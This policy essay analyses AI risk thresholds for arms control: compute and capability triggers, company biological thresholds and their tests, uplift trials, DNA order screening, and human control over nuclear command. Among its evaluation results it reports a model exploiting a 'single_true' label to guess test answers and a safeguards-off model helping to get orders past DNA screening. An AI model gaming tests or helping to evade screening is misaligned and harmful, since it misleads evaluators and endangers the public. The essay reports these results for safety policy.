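Whether a threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose, and a single number cannot serve both purposes. If regulators want to watch the few most advanced models, whose abilities nobody yet understands, the threshold has to rise as companies train larger ones. If they want to control a particular dangerous ability, it has to fall, because the ability remains just as dangerous when it becomes cheaper to develop. In *California SB 53* (2025), the state legislature conceded that models behind the frontier, or from smaller companies, might pose catastrophic risks in future and need further legislation. Limits on biological and nuclear dangers require a falling threshold, which will eventually cover developers who are much harder to find.

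### Other ways thresholds fail

Compute can be the wrong proxy for ability even before the proxy becomes outdated. The link between the two is only an observed pattern, and it is looser for specialised tools. A developer can also make a finished model perform better by letting it use more compute on each answer. Experts disagree about whether a threshold should include that compute, which nobody can total in advance because it depends on how customers use the model.

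A state that knows a threshold can design a weapon to fall just below it. China designed its M20 missile for export with an advertised range of 280 km and a payload of 480 kg, just under both MTCR figures. CSIS's *DF-12 / M20* estimates that the version for China's own forces may fly more than 420 km. This is not cheating, since the regime covers only exports and China is not a member. The threshold may still have helped, because foreign buyers get a weaker missile if the advertised figures are true. But it did not stop the sale of a missile nearly as capable as a controlled one.

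AI developers could get around a threshold in similar ways, for instance by training slightly smaller models. Copying the MTCR too closely would create a larger loophole. Its annex does not control software or technology "in the public domain", which it defines as available without restrictions on further distribution. An AI agreement with the same exemption might release a developer from control as soon as it published a dangerous model, even though publication cannot be reversed.

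Thresholds also raise false alarms. Scholefield and colleagues describe researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. Suppose 100 models exceed a compute threshold and five of them could help someone do serious harm. A test that catches 80 per cent of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the harmless ones would flag four dangerous models and miss the fifth. It would also flag nine or ten harmless models, so about 70 per cent of its alarms would be false.

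A false alarm is a nuisance if it leads to another month of testing, but does real harm if it bans a useful medical tool. Righetti assumes that governments will have to prove a model dangerous before they can stop it, and wants tests designed to produce evidence that would convince them. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who proposed the 10^21 threshold, would make developers prove that their models are safe. The two approaches could lead a regulator to opposite decisions from the same test result, so an agreement has to settle who bears the burden of proof.

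A test may also stop distinguishing between models. If every leading model gets nearly full marks on a written exam, the exam can no longer show which of them could guide somebody through practical work. The test has failed if even full marks require less skill than the level the parties are worried about. Otherwise, the high scores may simply mean that all of the models are dangerous.

Finally, governments may set thresholds that restrict only their rivals, as Lewis says China did in conventional arms talks. Either the US or China could be tempted to do this with AI. A compute threshold would probably restrict American companies more, because they have more chips, while a threshold based on publishing weights would restrict Chinese developers of open models more. Excluding a major power from the negotiations may also cause disputes later, as the MTCR suggests. Wolfsthal (1994) summarised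 an argument by another researcher, Chen, that many disputes between Washington and Beijing over the regime concerned definitions, and that the two sides would have solved them if China had taken part in the original talks. That may be optimistic, because China also had a commercial interest in selling missiles.

### Several indicators, margins and revision

Using several indicators makes a threshold harder to game. Before the Paris AI summit of February 2025, the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, recommended in *AI risk thresholds* that governments combine compute with dangerous capabilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself. Where experiments are scarce, experts would set interim values by consensus, as they have done for radiation and food safety. The EU already has a partial version, because the Commission can designate a capable model as risky even if it is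 below the compute threshold. Bertuzzi reports that the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and other experts also favoured letting companies rebut the presumption that a model above the threshold is risky, which would reduce false alarms.

A rule that combines indicators must join them with "and" or "or", a choice that mattered a great deal in the two environmental treaties. A rule that applies when a model exceeds either the compute threshold or the capability threshold will miss fewer dangerous models but raise more false alarms. If a model has to exceed both, a dangerous one trained with little compute can escape the rule.

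A safety margin keeps a compute threshold effective as the compute needed for an ability falls between reviews. If that requirement falls threefold each year and the parties review the threshold annually, they can set it at a third of today's requirement, and it will still cover models with the ability on the day before the review. With a review every five years, as under the NPT and the BWC, the margin has to be 3^5, or 243. A threshold for an ability that now takes 10^26 operations would have to start at about 4 × 10^23, where it would cover a great many harmless models. With a smaller margin, it could miss some models with the ability before the next review.

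Scheduled reviews can keep the margin small. Miotti and Wasil want parties to meet in Geneva at least once a year to reconsider the threshold, and other researchers have suggested a review every couple of months. Reviews that frequent would also largely answer Lewis's objection about durability.

Who can revise a threshold matters as much as when it is revised. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold by itself, through a delegated act, and the AI Act requires it to do so when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary. In California, by contrast, lawmakers removed the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the bill covered and replaced it with an annual report that makes recommendations to the Legislature, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Elected lawmakers have more legitimacy than officials, but their other legislative work can delay revisions.

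When governments cannot agree to revise a threshold, one of them may change how it applies the threshold on its own. The MTCR's thresholds, a range of 300 km and a payload of 500 kg, were written with missiles in mind and fitted badly once large armed drones came into wide use. In July 2020 the first Trump administration decided to treat large drones that fly no faster than 800 km per hour as if they were in the regime's more lenient category, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes*. The Biden administration kept that policy. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) reported that in September 2025 the United States said it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of fighter aircraft, a change that could allow the sale of more than 100 MQ-9 drones to Saudi Arabia. The thresholds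 in the annex did not change, but exceeding them no longer had the same consequence for exports of American drones.

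## Thresholds for AI in biology

The leading American AI companies have already written thresholds for dangerous AI capabilities in biology into their own safety policies. They can change these thresholds, but negotiators looking for a shared threshold would probably start from the companies' wording.

### What the three policies cover

Anthropic and OpenAI each have two biological thresholds, one for models that could help beginners make known weapons and one for models that could help skilled people make new ones. Google DeepMind instead divides its levels by severity of risk. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) added a "tracked" level in April for risks that are significant but fall short of the existing "critical" level.

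The thresholds for known weapons, with Google DeepMind's critical level as it stood in 2025, compare as follows:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is helped | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Actors with low to medium resources |
| To do what | Create or obtain, and deploy, chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential | Create known biological or chemical threats | Cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
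| What follows | Filters on requests, vetted access and security for the model | No release until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk | A response plan, and release once the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Models treated as reaching it | Claude Opus 4 was the first, in May 2025 | ChatGPT agent was the first, in July 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached an earlier alert threshold in August 2025 |

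The thresholds for new weapons assume more capable users. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the user is a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. A model crosses the threshold if it lets such a team do work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists, and if the resulting weapon could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches the equivalent threshold, called Critical, if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering cycle with no human involved.

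In June 2025, OpenAI executives expected some successors of the company's o3 model to reach the lower threshold, High (Fortune, 2025). The company applied that level to ChatGPT agent a month later. In November 2026, it placed GPT-6.2 Astra and its sister model Sol at the same level, according to the finding quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). It has not treated either model as Critical in biology.

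Anthropic and OpenAI have therefore been selling models above their thresholds for known weapons for well over a year. Those thresholds can still determine which safeguards a model needs, but they can no longer serve as a warning. The thresholds for new weapons are more useful for anticipatory arms control.

### Close enough to share?

The three companies agree on quite a lot. All of them worry about people who could not do the work alone, and all require safeguards before a model above the threshold reaches the public. Anthropic and OpenAI also took precautions when they could not rule out that a model was dangerous. A shared rule might require tested safeguards before the release of any model that could significantly help someone with an ordinary science degree make a known weapon of mass casualties. None of the companies would have to change much to comply.

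OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic, in its threshold for new weapons, compares it with the best AI models of 2023. A fixed date matters because a model that adds little to what last year's models can do may add a great deal to what someone could do with a textbook and a search engine. If companies always compared a new model with the latest ones, capabilities could increase greatly without any single release crossing the threshold.

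Google DeepMind's framework allows the company to consider what other public models can do when it decides whether to release its own. The company considers the added risk probably low if those models are equally capable and have few safeguards. A company that releases a capable model with few safeguards can therefore loosen the rules for others.

Anthropic argues that if one company paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. In February 2026 it therefore separated the measures it will take regardless of its competitors, including keeping its existing biological safeguards, from stricter ones that it recommends but will not commit to alone. This is a good argument for a shared threshold, since each company would find it easier to be strict if the others were.

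Other differences would need negotiation. Anthropic's threshold covers both making and deploying a weapon, whereas OpenAI's lower threshold requires only making one. A model that was useful for making a weapon but not for deploying it could cross OpenAI's lower threshold but not Anthropic's.

The companies also differ in how capable a thief they plan for. The research organisation RAND has devised a five-level security scale. Google DeepMind now aims for slightly above level 2 against misuse, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Anthropic thinks the whole industry would probably need about level 4 once models can help make new weapons.

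Thresholds for AI in biology largely omit states. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" (Anthropic, 2026), but its current policy has no separate biological threshold for states. This is understandable for a company that sells to the public, but the largest known violation of the Biological Weapons Convention was a state programme.

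### How a company decides that a model has crossed

Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI publishes its tests and what it calls "indicative" pass marks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, reports four written tests of whether a model can solve problems that arise in laboratory work:

| Test | Pass mark | Score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
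|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems (322 questions) | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published methods (108) | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Knowledge rarely written down (60) | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished methods (156) | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers because safety training can hide a model's knowledge. This raises the number of tests GPT-6 Astra passes from two to three, out of four. As a precaution, OpenAI treated the model as High, but said that further laboratory trials with people could change that conclusion.

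States could easily end up disputing the scoring rule. SecureBio, the non-profit organisation that supplied the virology questions, leaves out refused questions and scored a pre-release version of the same model at 57.8 per cent. Three reasonable ways of treating refusals therefore produced scores of about 56, 58 and 63 per cent. The model would have exceeded a treaty threshold of 60 per cent under only one of them.

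The human pass marks are based on small groups. OpenAI sets three of them at the score that about a fifth of experts reach. For the unpublished methods, it tested 12 experts, so the pass mark is close to the third-best person's score. Testing 12 different experts might have changed it by several points.

However, expert scores are no longer a demanding standard. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), published on 2 December, reports that OpenAI's newest model scored about 61 per cent on the virology test, against an expert baseline of 21.6 per cent. The model did slightly better than GPT-6 Astra on some tests and worse on others, and SecureBio found no distinct step change. OpenAI is considering retiring two of its four tests for the High threshold because they may no longer distinguish between models.

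For the Critical threshold, OpenAI uses four tests of biological prediction, based on data that models are unlikely to have seen. GPT-6 Astra failed all four, scoring 0.40 on one that had a pass mark of 0.60. OpenAI consulted 14 outside experts about the three newest tests and still describes their pass marks as preliminary.

In an older OpenAI test, the model had to identify which candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many were right. Some versions of the model inferred that there was only one, because a label in the test software contained the words "single_true". OpenAI has retired that test. OpenAI built both the model and the test and still left in this clue, so a treaty body writing tests for several companies' models will probably leave in similar clues.

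### Trials with people

The thresholds concern what a person can do with an AI system, which a test score for the model alone doesn't measure. The relevant quantity is uplift, or how much the system raises someone's chance of completing a task over what other resources allow. The best way to measure uplift is to randomly assign people to work with or without the system.

The research organisation Active Site published the most relevant trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, in February 2026. In a real laboratory, 153 novices attempted harmless tasks that resemble steps in producing a virus. Half could use leading AI models from mid-2025 as well as the internet, and the others had only the internet. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent).

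The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. The largest gap was on a task where 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without it, though this difference could have been due to chance. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI may have lowered the chance of success by about a quarter, more than doubled it, or had an effect somewhere in between.

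Another trial from the same month had a very different result. Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, and SecureBio gave novices biology problems to solve at a computer. Novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as novices without them, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline.

Both results can be right. The models answered questions very well, and novices could pass those answers on. In the laboratory, the novices also had to carry out the work, notice when something had gone wrong and describe it accurately to the model. These models would count as dangerous under a threshold based on written tests, but there would have been no evidence of danger under one based on completed laboratory work.

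### How large a trial has to be

Few people complete the whole sequence, which makes uplift hard to detect. Suppose 2 per cent of unaided novices would succeed and a model raises this to 6 per cent. Four more people in every 100 who tried would then succeed, which is a lot when each success could be a catastrophe.

Researchers usually want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, and accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. For two success rates p₁ and p₂, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

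n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The factor 7.84 comes from those two error rates. With p₁ = 0.02 and p₂ = 0.06, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.076 / 0.0016, or about 370 people in each group. With about 77 people in each group, as in the Active Site trial, the chance of detecting a rise from 2 to 6 per cent would be about 25 per cent. The internet group in that trial had a success rate of 6.6 per cent, and the trial could reliably detect only a rise from there to about 22 per cent or more.

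The trial's result is also compatible with a fairly large effect. By the standard approximation, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference in success rates runs from about nine percentage points worse with AI to six points better, which would nearly double the success rate. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but only weak evidence that they gave no dangerous help.

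Trials in which nobody succeeds can be even more misleading. If 50 people try with a model's help and all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 6 per cent.

Researchers can get more information from a small trial by measuring easier steps. A rise in the success rate from 20 to 60 per cent is also a trebling, but 20 people in each group are enough to detect it. But uplift on separate steps may not carry over to the whole sequence, because one persistent failure is enough to stop a project.

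An agreement should therefore specify the smallest rise in success that the parties care about, and require trials large enough to detect it. It also has to define a novice and set out what the comparison group may use, since existing studies differ on both. Without such rules, a developer could run a small trial, find nothing significant and declare its model safe.

The other difficulty is that evidence goes out of date quickly. At a Federation of American Scientists meeting of experts in June 2025, one participant pointed out that research then shaping policy had come out in 2024 and used models created in 2022. The Active Site trial took about eight months from its first participants to publication, and the companies have since replaced the models it tested several times. Running a trial that large for every release is unrealistic, but regulators could run one a year and use written tests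 in between, provided they check that the two kinds of result are correlated.

### Does practical skill still stand in the way?

Sceptics think the concern about knowledge overlooks the real obstacles. They say biological work depends on tacit knowledge gained at the bench and, like Lewis, that a finished agent is still hard to use as a weapon. History partly supports them. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, yet its biological attacks in the early 1990s failed.

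The laboratory trial is the best recent evidence for their view. Written tests of tacit knowledge are partial evidence against it. A model that can explain why an experiment usually fails can give a beginner some of what they would otherwise learn from a supervisor, but it can't give them manual skill.

The sceptics' case also depends on the task and the year of the models tested. The novices in the trial used models from mid-2025, and newer models handle long tasks much better. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes how OpenAI has begun to test how much of a simulated laboratory workflow a model can carry out by itself. Simulations leave out spilled samples and mislabelled tubes, so success in them would not prove the sceptics wrong. But if cloud laboratories take over the handwork, the need for practical skill will be less of a safeguard than it is now.

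The sceptics' better argument is probably that biological weapons are hard to use, because no trial can ethically test this and written tests provide little evidence about it. But the difficulty varies by weapon, since an agent that spreads from person to person takes less skill to disperse than one that does not. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), a report on the June meeting, warns against overconfidence in both directions, because impressive answers from AI do not always produce results in the laboratory and today's obstacles may not last.

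For now, the need for practical skill is a reason to expect few beginners to succeed. It is a much weaker reason to dismiss the thresholds for new weapons, because those are defined for a trained team that already has the skill.

### Biological design tools

In September 2025, scientists at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported the first complete virus genomes designed with AI. They used the design tools Evo 1 and Evo 2, which learn patterns in DNA much as a chatbot learns patterns in text. Of roughly 300 designs, 16 produced working viruses, which infect bacteria and cannot infect people. Such viruses could be useful against bacteria that resist antibiotics.

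The team started from a well-understood natural virus and had the skill to build and test the designs, so its work does not show whether beginners could do the same. It does show that an expert with these tools can now make working viruses that do not exist in nature.

Predicting how viruses behave is still difficult for general models. In one of OpenAI's tests for the Critical threshold, GPT-6 Astra had to forecast how a virus that infects bacteria would change over 30 days. It scored 13.13 but needed 9.40 or lower.

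Compute thresholds mostly do not cover biological design tools. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per connection in the model for each unit of training data. Evo 1 has about 7 billion connections and learned from about 300 billion DNA letters, which gives 1.3 × 10^22 operations. This is below even the special threshold of 10^23 that the revoked 2023 American order set for biological models. The largest version of Evo 2 used about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, still less than a quarter of the EU's threshold, which applies only to general-purpose models.

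Many of the tools come from university groups that publish everything. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research finding that 23 per cent of the highest-performing biological tools had high potential for misuse, and that 61.5 per cent of those were fully open. Only 3 per cent of 375 tools surveyed had any safeguards. A rule for a few large companies would miss most of these developers, who often have no security staff and may not see AI policy as relevant to their work.

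The distinction between design tools and frontier models is also becoming less clear. SecureBio tests whether an AI agent can rebuild published biological tools using only the scientific papers. With its biological safeguards removed, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 78 to 107 per cent of the original tools' performance, depending on the task. If a general model can rebuild a tool from its description, withholding the tool gives less protection, and safeguards on the general model matter more.

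### Data, access and DNA orders

Since no single threshold covers both chatbots and small academic tools, several proposals place controls elsewhere.

Restricting data would take effect earliest, before a model is trained. A model learns less about dangerous viruses if its developers leave out the most sensitive measurements of how those viruses behave. For this reason, Evo's developers left out viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. In the journal *Science* in early 2026, Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University and other researchers proposed sorting biological data into five levels. Most data would stay open, and access would be stricter for the small part that would most improve a dangerous model. This can only work well for new data, because nobody can withdraw what is already in public databases. Retraining an open model on the missing kind of data can also restore some of the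 knowledge its developers tried to keep out.

Under managed access, a provider checks who users are before letting them use a tool's riskier functions, then watches for misuse. The Federation of American Scientists suggests matching the checks to the risk. Companies already manage access to some models. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) describes trust-based access to a model for the life sciences, and OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* describes a programme that opens its models to trusted developers working on pandemic defences. Managed access suits a company that runs its model on its own computers, but a university group that now simply uploads a file would have to vet strangers and keep a service running.

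Many laboratories buy DNA from companies that make it to order, and these companies can screen orders before a design becomes physical DNA. They compare each order with sequences of concern and check that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. This works whether the customer got the idea from a chatbot, a design tool or a book. The 2024 US framework tied screening to federal research funding, so it did not cover buyers who used their own money.

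AI is also making screening harder. On SecureBio's test of whether an agent can get orders past commercial screening software, GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards scored 69.8 per cent, slightly less than its predecessor. An early version with OpenAI's outer filters switched off refused only 2.1 per cent of such requests. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied a new version that refused all of them. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the public was not exposed, but the results show that screening software needs regular updates.

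DNA screening is nevertheless the control states could most easily agree on first. An industry consortium with members in the United States, Europe and China has screened orders voluntarily since 2009, and the International Organization for Standardization published a standard that includes screening in 2024. Governments would mainly have to require what responsible suppliers already do, which would remove the price advantage of suppliers that don't screen. They would not have to define AI, choose a benchmark or reveal anything about their own models. The requirement would also fit BWC parties' existing duty to prevent weapons work on their territory.

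Limits on new data could come next, because research funders and journals can apply them before publication and they would affect only a small share of data. Agreement on access to tools will be harder, because someone has to decide which foreign scientists to trust, and the BWC promises all its parties the fullest possible exchange for peaceful purposes. If an American company turns away a researcher in Tehran or Lagos, that researcher loses some of the exchange the convention was supposed to provide.

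## Limits on AI in nuclear decisions and proliferation

Controls on data, tools and DNA orders suit biology but do little about nuclear weapons, because the most important users there are governments. AI in nuclear command and AI that helps states build weapons also need separate limits, because a rule that keeps a president in charge of launches would not stop a secret weapons programme elsewhere, and a chatbot filter would not affect the software in an early-warning centre.

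### How the human-control rule developed

Governments have mostly tried to limit AI in nuclear command and control by promising that people will stay in charge. The United States, Britain and France made this promise in a joint paper for the 2022 NPT review conference. They repeated it in France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), which commits them to human control "for all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to the warnings and advice that reach a president.

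In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi made a narrower agreement to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This brought in China but did not cover anything that happens before the decision.

Mexico then took the subject to the UN General Assembly, which adopted resolution 80/23 on 1 December 2025. The resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demands that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, whether or not these contain AI. It also urges the nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that such systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The resolution is not legally binding, and Mexico stressed that it created no new body and would cost nothing.

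The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted in favour, and six of them voted against, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic.

Russia gave its reasons in the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), a transcript of the disarmament committee's debate, and India gave its own in *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, gives a second-hand account of China's and Pakistan's reasons.

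| State | Vote | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain, France | Against | The text says too little about the potential benefits of AI |
| Russia | Against | Premature; no agreed definition of AI or human control; nuclear-armed states should discuss it first, as part of wider strategic stability |
| Israel, North Korea | Against | Both explained other nuclear votes on 30 October without mentioning this one |
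| China | Abstained | Similar to the other nuclear powers' reasons |
| India | Abstained | Humans will decide, but the concepts need more work, AI might improve command systems, and nobody should stigmatise a whole technology |
| Pakistan | Abstained | The text overlooks nuclear risks from AI outside command systems, and differences in how states run those systems and what they disclose |

The complaint about benefits is a weak reason for voting no. The resolution does not forbid AI in command systems, and its preamble welcomes AI that could help verify disarmament. Australia also wanted more balance but voted in favour. RSIS suggests that the nuclear-armed states wanted to prevent even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their behaviour. They may also have disliked the call to publish policies, since they disclose very little about these systems.

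Russia had a better point about definitions, but the resolution calls for states to develop "common understandings", which might produce one. At the NPT conference in May 2026, Russia objected to similar wording as unnecessary. Egypt complained that Mexico had given up much of the resolution's ambition to win wider support, and that the nuclear-weapon states had rejected it anyway.

The United States voted against a separate resolution on military AI in general, but for a different reason. The Assembly adopted that resolution by 167 votes to 5. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the American delegation, which had supported a similar text in 2024, said this one risked "creating a global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology. Britain and France opposed only the nuclear resolution, so fear of global governance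 does not explain their votes against it.

### The rule in 2026

In July 2026 more than 200 people met at the Vatican to discuss AI and nuclear war. They included Nobel laureates, nuclear experts, religious leaders and AI specialists from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They issued the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Rome Declaration* (2026), which holds that an automated system should never make the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon. It also calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems.

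The declaration's term "reckless" would work poorly in a treaty, because no government thinks its own engineers are reckless. The declaration does better when it asks nuclear-armed states to review their systems for ways that AI could manipulate them, and to give leaders more time to decide. *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) quotes Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, who thought the declaration's practical value would depend on whether governments turned its principles into rules.

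Mexico kept pressing the issue after Resolution 80/23 put it on the provisional agenda for the Assembly's 2026 session. *México busca impedir que IA decida uso de armas de destrucción masiva* (Luna, 2026) reports that on 3 November the Mexican foreign secretary, Roberto Velasco, described an initiative to keep AI from making decisions about the use of weapons of mass destruction. In early December, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons also called for human control of nuclear weapons, at a meeting the nuclear powers did not attend, according to Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares*.

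After the Trump-Xi talks in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He counted this among the trip's major achievements, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026). *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him more fully as saying that advanced AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

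This understanding covers conventional war, which the 2024 statement did not. It is also looser, because a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it, and Bessent did not say which actions count as major. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). On nuclear weapons, the sentence Biden and Xi agreed on in 2024 is still the two countries' clearest joint statement.

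### Three hard cases

Human control is "meaningful" if people actually make the decision and can question and override the machine's advice. Almost everyone accepts this in the abstract, so applying it to particular systems is more useful.

Even when people make every decision, software can largely determine what those decisions are about. Suppose an early-warning centre receives more data than its officers can read, and software ranks the signals so that the officers see only the most alarming. They can reject any item on the list, but they cannot question what the software left out, such as a routine maintenance report that would have explained the alarm.

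Suppose the software recommends a response based on 40 reports, and the leader has three minutes to decide. If the duty team needs 30 seconds to check each report, it can check six. If the recommendation depends on one false report and the team picks reports at random, it has a 15 per cent chance of finding it. The leader can reject the recommendation but has almost no grounds for doing so. A larger staff could check more reports but would then have to agree on what it had found.

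The last case is a system that launches nuclear weapons if the leaders are killed. The Soviet Union built something close to this, known as Perimeter, in the 1980s. According to later accounts by people who worked on it, leaders could switch it on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the high command, authority would pass to a few officers in a bunker, who would decide whether to launch.

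A fully automatic version would remove those officers and fail the test, even if a government argued that its leaders had made the decision in advance, when they switched the system on. At the moment of launch, nobody could ask whether the explosions were an accident or whether the other side had already stopped fighting.

A system that launches nuclear weapons automatically might not count as AI. RSIS uses the term for systems trained on large datasets, not those that follow pre-programmed rules, and a few such rules would be enough to trigger a launch. A ban should therefore cover any automated launch, however simple the software.

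The existing promises deal with these cases very unevenly:

| Promise | Software that ranks warnings | Three-minute advice | Automatic retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France | Covered, if ranking is "critical to informing" a decision | Allowed | Ruled out |
| United States and China, 2024 | Not covered | Allowed | Unclear, if leaders can decide in advance |
| Resolution 80/23 | Needs human oversight of an unspecified kind | Probably allowed | Ruled out |
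| Rome Declaration | Ruled out only if "reckless" | Arguably ruled out, because control must be "meaningful" | Ruled out |
| Trump-Xi understanding, 2026 | Allowed, if a human is involved | Allowed | Ruled out, if "autonomous" covers it |

### Why people go along with the machine

A person involved in a decision is a safeguard only if they sometimes disagree with the software. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid even when other evidence shows it is wrong. People miss problems that the aid does not flag, and they follow its bad advice.

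Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999) demonstrated both errors. Students monitored instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to flag an event, students using it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without it. Students with the aid also often followed its wrong recommendations, even though other instruments, which they knew to be accurate, contradicted it.

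Experts are better at resisting wrong suggestions from AI, but not good enough. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 breast scans to classify, with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced readers classified about 82 per cent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 46 per cent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from about 80 per cent to 20 per cent. The radiologists were doing their ordinary work, without the pressure of a supposed missile attack.

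The effect also depends on what people know about AI. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from a human or an AI system. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and over-reliance levelled off among people who knew more. A short familiarisation course might therefore lead officers to rely on AI too much.

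None of these experiments involved nuclear commanders, who train for years and know the consequences of a mistake. In a famous counterexample from 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly decided that a satellite warning of American missiles was false, partly because it showed so few of them and ground radar had not confirmed it. But the system he distrusted was new and known to be faulty. An officer would find it much harder to doubt software that had been right for ten years. RSIS also notes that AI recommendations can look more objective than human ones, especially to people under pressure.

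### The dangers before the final decision

A rule that a person must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons would ban something that the main nuclear powers show little sign of wanting. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, reproduces Alice Saltini's comparison of what American, Chinese and Russian sources say about AI. Sources from all three countries discuss using it for early warning, decision support and targeting, and Russian sources also mention support for planning retaliation. The rule would allow all of these uses, provided that a person gives the order.

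An agreement not to automate nuclear retaliation is worth having, because some state may one day be tempted to automate it. But software that misleads a human is the more likely danger.

The arithmetic of false alarms shows why. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of a real attack on an ordinary day is one in a million. The warning software detects 99 per cent of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. When it does raise an alarm, the probability that an attack is under way is

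0.99 × 10^-6 / (0.99 × 10^-6 + 10^-4) ≈ 1 per cent

So about 99 alarms in 100 would be false, even though the software's stated accuracy looks excellent. If a crisis raised the daily chance of an attack to one in 1,000, an alarm from the same software would be right about 91 per cent of the time. This assumes that the software makes no more mistakes in a crisis than in peacetime, which is optimistic because crises produce unusual data and engineers have few real examples for training or testing the software.

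A second warning system helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first's. On an ordinary day, an alarm from both systems would then be right about 99 per cent of the time. But suppose the same AI model interprets the data for both, so that half the time one gives a false alarm, the other does too. An alarm from both would then be right only about 2 per cent of the time, even though it would look like confirmation to the leader.

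AI could also reduce the danger. ORF argues that better processing might improve early warning and prevent false alarms, and India made a similar point when it abstained. If software cuts false alarms tenfold in the example, an alarm on an ordinary day is right about 9 per cent of the time instead of 1 per cent. That is a real improvement, and a blanket ban on AI in warning systems would give it up. A standard for decision support would be better than a ban. It could have five parts:

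- No warning reaches a leader as confirmed unless two channels agree, with separate sensors and no shared AI model.
- The display shows the original data, the software's past error rate and the most plausible innocent explanation.
- Any time the software saves goes to the people deciding. If analysis takes two minutes instead of six, the leader gets the other four.
- Crews regularly work with the software switched off, so that they are still able to do without it.
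- Supervisors plant false warnings in exercises and record how often crews catch them.

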